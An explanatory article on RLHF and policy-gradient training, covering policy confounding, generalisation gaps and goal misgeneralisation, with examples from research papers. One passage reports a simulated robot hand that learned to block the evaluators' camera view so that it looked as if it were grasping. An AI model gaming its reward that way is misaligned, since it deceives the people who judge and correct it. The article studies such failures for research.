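# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: telling robust policies from solutions that worked by luck in one training run

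## How reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version AI companies use when nobody can write a formula for the reward, for example when the goal is a helpful answer. People compare outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained using RLHF.

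RLHF is now one of several stages that follow a language model's initial training on web text. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he was still revising in September 2026, developers first teach the model to reproduce example responses, then tune it to human preferences with RLHF or a related method. They often then run more reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a known answer or a unit test.

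Whatever the source of the reward, the program learns from data it produces itself. A high training score can mean that it learned the task, or that it came to rely on something that happened to go with reward during training and won't elsewhere. We can't tell which happened from the score alone.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, say 65°F. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 at every step when the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A sensible policy switches the heater on below 70°F and off at 70°F or above. Physics determines how fast the room warms and cools, and the thermostat can influence this only through its actions.

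One run from start to finish is an *episode* or *rollout*, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. If the room passes through 65, 67, 69, 71 and 70 degrees, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the return is 3. Many applications count later rewards for less, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the same episode is worth about 2.2. Both the policy and the room may behave randomly, so training aims at an average:

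J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over all episodes that the policy π could produce in the training environment.

### The policy gradient

In most current work the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Policy-gradient methods, which go back to an algorithm that Ronald Williams introduced in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, adjust those parameters directly. The algorithm runs the current policy, records what happened, and then changes the parameters:

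θ ← θ + α · Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here α is the step size, and ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The *advantage*, Aₜ, is the return from step t onwards minus the return expected from that state. The update makes actions more likely if they were followed by more reward than expected, and less likely if they were followed by less.

In an invented example, the thermostat is at 65°F and its policy there has a single parameter, θ. The probability of "on" is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so at θ = 0 the policy switches the heater on half the time. "On" leads to a return of 14 and "off" to a return of 6, so the expected return is 10. If the policy picks "on", it collects 14, an advantage of +4. The gradient term for "on" is 0.5 at this point, so a step size of 0.1 increases θ by 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of "on" rises from 50% to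 about 55%. If the policy picks "off" instead, the advantage is −4 and the gradient term is −0.5, so θ still increases by 0.2.

The update weights each action by the reward that followed it, whether or not the action caused that reward. If sunlight warms the room just after the policy switches the heater on, the update credits that action with the sun's warmth. Over many episodes, such coincidences average out if they are equally likely after either action. A coincidence that holds in every training episode doesn't average out, and the update strengthens the behaviour just as it would if the behaviour had caused the reward.

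After one step in the example, the policy picks "off" 45% of the time instead of 50%, so the next batch of episodes contains fewer trials of "off". If this happens over enough steps, "off" becomes so rare that, if its early trials were unlucky, there are few later trials to correct the policy.

In *actor-critic* methods, a second network, the critic, estimates the expected return in the formula for each state, while the policy itself is the actor. Subtracting the critic's estimate makes the updates much less noisy. The critic has to be updated along with the actor because the expected return changes as the policy changes. For example, once the thermostat picks "on" 55% of the time, the expected return at 65°F rises from 10 to 10.4.

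Two algorithms of this family are common in work on language models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much a single batch of data can change the probabilities of actions, because data from the old policy describe the new one less accurately as the two diverge. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek proposed for mathematical reasoning, uses no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

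### From demonstrations to a reward model

The reinforcement learning setting becomes simpler in some respects when it is applied to a language model. Lambert describes the prompt as the state and the entire response as the action, so one prompt and one response make up a whole episode. The policy receives a single reward for the complete response, usually without discounting. It starts as a model that already writes fluent text rather than from random weights.

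Later work treats OpenAI's recipe as the standard one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a direct forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors.

The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training GPT-3 to reproduce good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The loss on demonstrations outside the training set was lowest after one pass through the data, after which the model overfitted. But further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the team made 16 passes.

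The team's models then produced several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score either one, but comparisons lose some information. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which evaluators always value an action of type A at 1. They value an action of type B at 10 on the 40% of occasions when they notice its value, and at 0 on the other 60%. B has the higher expected reward, but A wins most of the comparisons.

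To turn choices into scores, most RLHF work uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. If the scores differ by 1, the probability for the higher-scoring response is 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is 88%. Adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change these probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

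The *reward model* is a network that computes these scores. Developers typically take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over all pairs. A pair's loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

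Disagreement among labellers limits how good a reward model can be. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula treats this disagreement as noise around one underlying score. Casper and colleagues object that people may really want different things, in which case the reward reflects the majority's preferences and treats everyone else's as error.

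### Optimisation with a KL penalty

The last stage needs no human labels. InstructGPT's policy started as the SFT model and wrote responses to prompts from a set of 31,000. The reward model scored the responses, and PPO used the scores to update the policy. But the reward model has only learned to score text like the text in its training comparisons, so a policy trained to raise the score can drift towards text that scores well but that nobody wants. Casper and colleagues note that language models often produce nonsense when training doesn't keep them close to the initial model.

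What holds them there is a charge for moving away, in terms of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt it compares the policy π with the starting model π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), with the sum running over all responses y

The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. It grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the starting model would hardly ever have produced. The full objective is then to maximise

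E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

which is expected reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, averaged over the training prompts. A larger β makes the penalty cheaper and so means *stronger* optimisation. This notation, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, also use, holds throughout. Readers who go to the original literature should be careful, because Ouyang and colleagues and Lambert both multiply the KL term by β itself, and a larger β in their formulas means weaker optimisation.

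The objective has an exact solution if one ignores the limits of real networks and lets the policy be any distribution over responses:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the optimum takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Take a prompt with just two possible responses, equally likely at the start, whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 0.1 the better-scoring response ends up with 52.5% of the probability. At β = 1 it has 73%, the same share as the Bradley-Terry formula gives for how often people prefer it. At β = 5 it has 99.3%. The people's preference is identical in all these cases, and the strength of optimisation alone decides whether the policy leans slightly towards a response or hardly ever gives anything else.

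A response with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability, however high its reward. The KL penalty therefore ties the result to the starting model's tendencies, good and bad. Training only approximates the formula. Shapira and colleagues treat PPO as a close approximation when it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible network, but developers often stop well before that.

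By 2026, according to Lambert, developers were repeating these stages over many rounds to train leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a popular recipe trains separate specialist models and then merges their skills into one model. Each round that starts from a previous model's outputs can again introduce that model's peculiarities into the data.

### Why the data are not independent samples

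In ordinary supervised learning, a model learns from a fixed collection of labelled examples, so a classifier that mistakes a wolf for a dog does not change which photograph comes next. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that supervised learning usually assumes training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. This assumption often fails in practice even for supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning it fails by construction, and in more than one way.

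Successive states within an episode resemble each other. A room at 65°F is at about 66°F a minute later, so a thousand readings from one night contain much less information than one reading from each of a thousand nights. RLHF on single responses mostly avoids this problem, since the prompts come from a dataset and one response doesn't determine the next prompt. But a similar problem occurred with the InstructGPT comparisons. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as one training item.

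Later data depend on the earlier policy. One can read this straight off the probability of an episode:

p(episode) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

The policy π affects the distribution of its own training data, unlike in supervised learning on a fixed dataset. A thermostat that learns early in training to leave the heater off will collect a lot of data about a cold room and almost none about what happens at 69°F, where it needs experience to improve. Researchers call such data *on-policy* because they come from the policy being trained and change along with it. Casper and colleagues list this dependence among the reasons why deep reinforcement learning is unstable and why its results depend so much on the starting weights. They also list the randomness of exploration and the general unpredictability of neural networks, so the feedback between policy and data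 doesn't explain all of the instability.

RLHF adds its own feedback loop. The policy generates the responses that labellers compare, their choices train the reward model, and the reward model is used to train the next policy. This loop was fairly weak for InstructGPT, because most of the comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, and only some involved policies already trained with reinforcement learning. However, Ouyang and colleagues point out that one can repeat the comparison and optimisation steps indefinitely, each time using the current best policy.

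Casper and colleagues describe how features that the reward model scores too highly can then become more common in the outputs, and so in the next set of comparisons, while features that it scores too low can disappear. If the reward model slightly undervalues short answers, for example, after some rounds the policy writes hardly any, and the labellers no longer see the comparisons between short and long answers that would reveal the error.

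Training the reward model once, on a fixed set of comparisons, avoids the loop, but the model's scores become less accurate as the policy moves away from the kind of text that the labellers judged. Developers usually compromise by collecting fresh comparisons at intervals. If they do this too often, they don't make full use of the labels they already have, but if they wait too long, the policy starts producing text that the reward model can't score reliably. There doesn't seem to be a general rule for choosing the interval.

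### Robust policies and fortuitous solutions

If the thermostat from the earlier example also has a clock, and every training episode begins at 6 a.m. in a room at 65°F with the same weather outside, two very different policies can earn the same return. One turns the heater on whenever the temperature is below 70°F. The other doesn't use the thermometer. It runs the heater for the first 15 minutes, then switches it on and off in a fixed pattern that happens to keep that room in range in that weather. If someone then opens a window in January, the first policy turns the heater on when the temperature falls below 70°F, but the second keeps to its timetable however cold the room gets.

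The thermometer policy is a *robust policy*, which means it keeps doing the intended task when conditions differ from those of training. The timetable is a *fortuitous solution*, which means it earns high reward in training by relying on something that holds only there. We can tell the two policies apart only under a *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the situations in training and those that come afterwards.

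The example is artificial, but the reason it works is general. J(π) is an average over the episodes that occur in training, so a state that never comes up in them contributes nothing to it. Two policies with equal training return can therefore take opposite actions in every state that training did not visit. Longer training on the same episodes won't help, because once the timetable collects all the available reward, its advantages average close to zero and the policy gradient barely changes it. The KL penalty doesn't help either, since RLHF computes it on the training prompts too.

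In practice, neural networks don't behave arbitrarily on new inputs, and a language model that starts from broad training on text already has a good deal of useful structure. The policy's behavior in new situations depends on that starting point, the design of the network and the details of the training run, and the reward doesn't directly determine it.

Kirk and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning research and found that much of it still evaluated policies on the exact environment they had trained on. These policies did badly on slightly altered versions of the environment, and often failed when only the random number that sets up an episode changed. An agent can learn habits that depend on the situations it usually encounters, and a test limited to those situations won't reveal the problem.

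The alternative is to train and test on different members of a family of environments. Procgen, a set of video games from OpenAI with computer-generated levels, is a standard example. Researchers train a policy on a fixed set of 200 levels, then measure its performance on the full range of levels the generator can produce, without further training. The drop from training return to test return is the *generalisation gap*.

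Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between training and test performance alongside the test performance itself. A policy that acts at random in both settings has a gap of zero. A policy that copes poorly with change might also have a gap of zero if the test levels are easier than the training levels.

They also argue that improving generalisation is not a well-defined task without further assumptions. A change to training that helps with one kind of novelty may hurt with another. Policies that cope with new levels from the same generator may still fail when the colours or camera angle change, as in the Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark made to test such changes. Calling a policy robust therefore means little without specifying which changes it is robust to.

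### Where a failure can come from

When a trained policy does something its developers didn't want, there are at least three quite different explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The reward may have been wrong. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of it. The hand learned to place itself between the evaluators' viewpoint and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping. The evaluators could not see the difference, so they gave this the same reward as a real grasp. Failures of this sort are present during training, and a different camera angle would have exposed this one without any change in the task. More generally, one can check for a wrong reward by judging behaviour during training by a standard other than the reward.

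A policy may also do the wrong thing elsewhere even if the reward was correct throughout training. Casper and colleagues treat this as a separate and fundamental problem: a policy can learn to pursue the wrong goal competently whenever the true goal occurred together with something else in training. The thermostat's timetable is an example. Every reward it received was accurate, since the room really was at the right temperature, so closer inspection of the rewards would not reveal the problem and better labels would not have prevented it. A test can expose the failure by separating the true goal from what accompanied it in training. If anything can repair it, training that includes such situations can.

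The result may also have been due to chance in the training run. The starting weights, the order of the data and the sampling of actions are all random, and they are fixed by a single number, the *random seed* (only approximately on large computing clusters). The thermometer policy and the timetable earn equal reward, so small accidents early in training can determine which one a run produces. The policy being trained generates the later data, so an early tendency toward one policy can grow. A developer who trains once and gets the thermometer policy may credit the method with a result that half of all runs would not have produced. The only way to find out is to repeat the run with other seeds and see how much the results vary, which is expensive for large language models.

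These explanations can be true at the same time. Chance may decide between solutions that the training data left open, and an error in the reward may make some of them more likely. The distinction between a wrong reward and a misgeneralising policy is also less clear in RLHF, because the reward itself comes from a network fitted to limited data. Casper and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can fit the same human feedback, even if the feedback is unlimited and every label is correct. A reward model can therefore be right on all the comparisons it learned from and wrong on the responses that the policy later produces.

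People can seldom check a reward model directly, because they use RLHF when they have no formula for the true reward. Instead, they usually train a policy on the reward model and have human raters judge its outputs. But this test also relies on human approval, so whatever misled the raters during training is likely to mislead them again.

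## A maze agent whose policy worked only on its usual route

The thermostat's timetable relied on training conditions that never varied. A policy can also create the regularity it comes to rely on. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows this in a maze small enough for readers to follow the cause step by step.

### The Frozen T-Maze

The agent, the program that acts according to the policy, starts at the left end of a small grid. A green goal and a purple goal lie at the right end. The agent receives a signal, green or purple, only in the starting cell. Reaching the goal of the signalled colour earns +1, and reaching the other one earns −1. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so the best policy takes a shortest path to the correct goal. After the start the agent observes only its own location, but its network also receives a stack of past observations, so the signal is still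 available.

The agent doesn't always need the signal all the way to the goal. Suppose it moves up on green and down on purple, then follows the upper path to the green goal or the lower path to the purple one. After the first step, its location reveals what the signal was, so a policy that ignores the signal from then on and stays on its path earns the full return. If the routes to the two goals shared some cells, the agent would still need the signal there. But other paths are just as short, so the reward doesn't favour one choice of routes over another.

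Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze with PPO. They periodically tested the agents in a copy of the maze with ice in the middle, where the agent slips from the upper cell to the lower one or vice versa. They averaged the returns over 10 random seeds. Early in training, the return rose both with and without ice. As the agents settled on fixed paths, the return stayed high without ice but fell with it. An agent that has seen green and slips onto the lower path continues to the purple goal, where it gets −1 instead of +1. Someone who monitored only the original maze would have had no reason to stop training when the agents coped best with ice.

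The drop on ice doesn't prove that the agents ignored the signal, so Suau and colleagues tested this directly. They took the observations an agent would have in each cell, swapped the remembered signal from green to purple, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. In the untrained network, the swap made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps of training, it made a large difference in the top right cell, close to the goals. By 30,000 steps this effect had weakened, and by 100,000 it had disappeared, while the effect in the starting cell kept growing. So the agents first learned to use the signal near the goals, where it would have helped them after a slip, and then lost this ability with further training.

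### How the policy creates the correlation

The paper's name for this is *policy confounding*. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate even though neither affects the other. Here the policy is the confounder, because it links the agent's location to the signal and therefore to the rewarded goal.

Suau and colleagues draw the maze as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. When the agent acts at random, no arrow runs from the signal to any action. The final reward depends on the signal and the final location, and one needs both to predict it. Under the optimal policy, an arrow runs from the signal to the first action, and through that action to every later location. The final location is now enough to predict the reward:

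R(location = green goal) = +1, but R(do(location = green goal)) = +1 or −1

The *do* operator, from causal inference, means that something outside the policy sets the location, whatever the policy would have done. The ice does roughly this when it moves the agent to the other path independently of the signal.

This correlation comes from the agent's own behavior, not from where designers placed things in the maze, and it grows as the policy becomes more consistent. If the two signals are equally common and the agent takes the matching path in 90% of episodes, 90% of its visits to the upper path follow a green signal. On that path, only the other 10% of visits train the network to use the signal. In these experiments, PPO collected batches of 128 steps, or about 16 trips along a shortest path. Once the agent takes the wrong path in only one trip out of 100, about 85% of batches contain no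 example of that mistake.

The paper defines a *state representation* as the subset of the available variables that the network uses. A representation is *Markov* if those variables and the chosen action are enough to predict the reward and the variables' next values, in every state and for every action. In the maze, a Markov representation must include both the location and the signal. A representation is *π-Markov* if it meets the same condition in the states that the policy π visits, for the actions that π takes there. Under the optimal policy with two separate paths, the location alone is π-Markov from the second step onwards.

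Following a fixed policy never requires more information than coping with every possible situation (Proposition 1 in the paper). It sometimes requires less, because a policy that never takes some action also never visits the states that only this action leads to, so the network has fewer states to tell apart. Under Theorem 1, whenever the smaller representation leaves out something that a minimal Markov representation needs, the policy has confounded the smaller representation. The evidence that training will find the smaller representation comes from the experiment with the swapped signal, since neither the proposition nor the theorem implies it.

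### Keys, diversions and clocks

Forgetting an early signal is only one form of the problem. In Key2Door, another of the paper's environments, the agent has to collect a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. The current observation doesn't show whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key, so it has the key by the time it approaches the door and can rely on its location alone. Suau and colleagues then started the trained agent next to the door without the key, though in training it had always had the key at that location.

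In Diversion, the agent needs no memory because it observes its row and column at every step. The best route stays in the top row, so an agent that has learned this route can ignore the row. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row, where it needs to take a different action in the same column. PPO did badly in this test too, so the problem isn't limited to agents that need memory.

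A policy can even learn to depend on a variable unrelated to the task. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid observes both its location and the time. If it always starts in the same place and takes the same actions, it can infer its location from the time and choose its actions based on the time alone. Suau and colleagues cite related findings in more complex environments, including agents that used a game's timer or background clouds as cues.

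They call the ability these agents lack *out-of-trajectory generalisation*, meaning that the policy still works when the agent leaves its usual route within the same environment. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It usually reaches the coffee machine by a corridor. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room, where it has only ever gone to make copies, and returns with a copy instead of coffee. The robot could have taken that route during training, and its reward there would have been the same. A wet floor or an order for a glass of water, by contrast, would be a new situation of the kind covered by most research on generalisation. They acknowledge that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since a blocked corridor is also a change to the office.

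These experiments don't involve human feedback or a language model, and Suau and colleagues designed their grids to expose the effect. They leave open how often the effect occurs in realistic settings. It is probably weaker for RLHF on single responses, where the policy has no influence on the next prompt. A language model that works through a long task with tools is closer to the maze agent, since its earlier actions determine what it sees later.

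### Keeping unusual routes in the data

If the policy fails off its usual route because its training data narrow as it settles, keeping the data broad should help. Suau and colleagues tried this with DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that estimates the return of each action and learns from a buffer of stored steps. The buffer can hold data from many earlier policies, including early ones that wandered the maze. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, DQN still performed optimally in all three mazes and their altered versions long after it had found the best policy. With a buffer of only 10,000, its performance on the altered versions fell. The buffer discards its oldest entries first, so a small one soon contains little except steps from the latest policy's usual route.

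Random exploration also helped in some cases. DQN normally stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, but when it continued to take a random action 10% of the time, it handled the ice even with the small buffer. PPO kept its performance on ice when random actions replaced 20% of its own. The same remedies worked in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

Exploration also has drawbacks. A physical robot may not be able to try random actions safely, and enough noise can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that sometimes stumbles should take a longer path near a cliff than one that never does. The paper presents these remedies as partial and states that it has no complete answer.

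### Advantages give rare cases more weight

PPO's failure is a bit puzzling because its policy-gradient update uses the advantage, which Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* counteracts policy confounding. Subtracting the expected return to get the advantage reduces noise in the update but doesn't change its average direction, so any other benefit has to come from training on limited batches of data.

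Suppose the network uses only the agent's location, so that having the key and not having it look the same. Let p be the share of one particular combination of state and action among all the cases that look alike, Q its expected return, and Q′ the average expected return of the others. The expected return at that location is then pQ + (1 − p)Q′, and subtracting it from Q gives the advantage:

A = Q − [ pQ + (1 − p)Q′ ] = (1 − p)(Q − Q′)

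The more common a case is, the closer 1 − p is to zero and the smaller its advantage, while rare cases keep nearly their full weight. Suau calculates this effect in a version of Key2Door where the agent can observe whether it has the key. The table shows the results at the cell next to the door for a network that uses only the agent's location.

| Probability of taking the best action | Visits on which the agent has the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
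|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The expected return in every row is 1 with the key and 0 without it. An update that uses these returns directly makes moving right more likely when the agent has the key, and does nothing when the agent moves right without it. An update that uses advantages instead strongly reduces the probability of moving right after the rare failure.

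The table also suggests why random actions didn't fix the Key2Door failure in the earlier paper. Even a policy that takes the wrong action 10% of the time almost never arrives at the door without the key, so the training data hardly ever include the situation the test creates.

Suau trained agents with PPO and the simpler REINFORCE algorithm in near-identical versions of the three environments, again with 10 seeds. Agents trained on advantages did well both on and off their usual routes, while those trained on raw expected returns did well only on their usual routes. Larger batches helped the agents trained on raw returns in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

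Suau hypothesises that PPO failed in the earlier experiments because most implementations normalise the advantages, rescaling them within each batch before the update. When a batch contains almost nothing but the usual cases, their advantages are all tiny, and dividing by their equally tiny spread makes them large again. In his experiments, PPO did badly on the altered environments with normalisation and well without it. This routine implementation choice determined whether the agent learned the task or a habit, but one would hardly notice its effect from the training return.

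The reweighting may not explain the whole improvement. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept taking many different paths, while those trained on raw returns settled on one path per signal. A wider range of paths would itself protect against policy confounding, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of the reweighting. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, and says using advantages doesn't guarantee that a policy will rely on the right variables.

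### Training on states the task doesn't need

These remedies all target states the agent could have reached during training. Exploration also seems to help with states the agent could not have reached, which is harder to explain. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) trained DQN agents in a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, with a replay buffer large enough to keep every step. Agents that explored longer earned about the same return in training but acted optimally in more of the states they could have reached. They also did better from new starting points, even when the doorways were in positions that never occurred in training.

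Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) later studied the same kind of grid in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. They added a small fraction of random steps to DQN's buffer, trained on 200 layouts, and tested on 200 others that could not be reached by any exploration of the training layouts. Training performance hardly changed, and performance on the new layouts improved slightly. But the *value error* increased. This is the gap between the return the network predicts for each action and the return the best policy would obtain, averaged over all states in the training layouts.

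The result looks paradoxical because DQN chooses its actions by comparing these predictions, so one would expect a network with worse predictions on its training layouts to do worse on new ones too. The extra steps also came from parts of the training layouts that the agent didn't need for its task.

The paper's explanation is that the random steps have two opposite effects. It illustrates the helpful one with a cross-shaped grid in which the agent has to reach the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own background colour and starting arm. On the best routes, each colour always goes with the same action, so the network can learn to act on colour alone. PPO learned all four versions perfectly but then failed on a white background. If training also includes the other arms in each version, every colour occurs with every action, so colour no longer predicts what to do. The extra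 states work like *data augmentation*, the common practice of adding altered copies of training images so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant features.

The harmful effect arises because DQN computes the target for each prediction from the reward plus its own prediction for the next state. If exploration visits a state once and moves on, the agent may never have tried the action that its policy would take next, so the target includes an untested estimate. To fit a wrong target, the network has to learn a new accidental pattern, such as a particular colour combined with a particular position. In the four-room experiment, breaking old correlations apparently helped slightly more than adding new ones hurt.

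If this is right, extra states with accurate targets should help more. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this with a method called Explore-Go. Each training episode begins with a random number of pure exploration steps, which the agent doesn't train on. The agent then starts the task from wherever it ended up, so it learns what its own actions lead to in these unusual places. The method improved results on new layouts for both DQN and PPO, although PPO's training performance got worse. The agents improved despite training on less data, since the exploratory steps counted towards the total.

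A method that keeps exploring throughout training covered more of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go, but had a larger value error and did worse on new layouts. This fits the researchers' explanation, though they say the comparison doesn't fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a particular place or position.

The Explore-Go paper treats policy confounding as complementary to its own account. However, Explore-Go would not work unchanged in the Frozen T-Maze, because it clears the agent's memory of past observations after the exploration phase. That would erase the signal, which appears only once in the maze.

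## Game agents that learned the wrong goal

The agents in the Frozen T-Maze failed when the ice pushed them off their usual route. An agent can also keep its skill in a new situation but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as its first demonstrations. They originally called it "objective robustness failure" and took the current name from Rohin Shah and colleagues when the paper was published in 2022.

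In these games, unlike in policy confounding, the misleading correlation was already in the training levels, and the agents received the correct reward throughout.

### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The levels differed enough that memorising a sequence of moves would not have worked, so the agents had to learn to jump and dodge.

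The researchers then put the coin in a random place the agents could reach. Across several random seeds, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had required the same behaviour in every training level, so the reward couldn't favour one goal over the other. Going right was a *proxy goal*, one that requires nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

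The paper gives two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to teach real skill, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not afterwards. Most practical tasks probably meet both, but the agent could still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns also depends on the solutions that the network and training algorithm tend to produce. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it uses simpler features or is achieved more often than the intended goal.

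When the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. The researchers also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so they probably hadn't ignored it completely.

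The wrong goal was harder to correct in a maze game. In training, a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner, and the trained agents went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, which they enlarged in steps. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because going to the corner still brings an agent close to cheese that is two squares away. Cheese in that position is therefore weak evidence against "go to the corner", while a coin in the middle of a level is much stronger evidence against "go right".

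An agent can learn a proxy that doesn't match the reward perfectly. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys at the top of the screen.

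### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Langosco and colleagues separate goal misgeneralisation from plain incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's moves. The first is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the second is that it follows a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it. For each explanation, they average the probability of the moves over all the goals or rules the agent might have. They classify a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward in the test and its moves are more probable on average under the goal explanation.

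They tested this definition on movements they constructed in a small grid. When the movements led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that they came from a goal-directed policy. When the movements were random except along one memorised route, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and researchers have to choose in advance which goals to consider. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify formally what counts as low reward. In practice, researchers usually look at what the agent does and ask whether a plausible proxy explains it.

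More than one proxy goal may fit an agent's behavior. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of simply going right, so Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of the return across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

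Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the agents went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times they reached it. The actor had learned to go right even though the critic had learned to value the wall, so anyone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The researchers add that an actor could misgeneralise in this way even if its critic had learned the correct values.

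### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another of their mazes, the agents learned to reach a yellow line that could be anywhere, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding cases where they had to cross the red line to reach it. The agents seem to have learned colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it. In about half of the levels they sampled, the red line disappeared completely, so the agent couldn't see it to choose it. The gem disappeared in only about 20%.

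They built a simpler version with a 5 × 5 maze, no dead ends, and objects that stayed visible. This cut a training run from about 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which fixed the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most still chose the yellow gem over a red line, although several had no preference.

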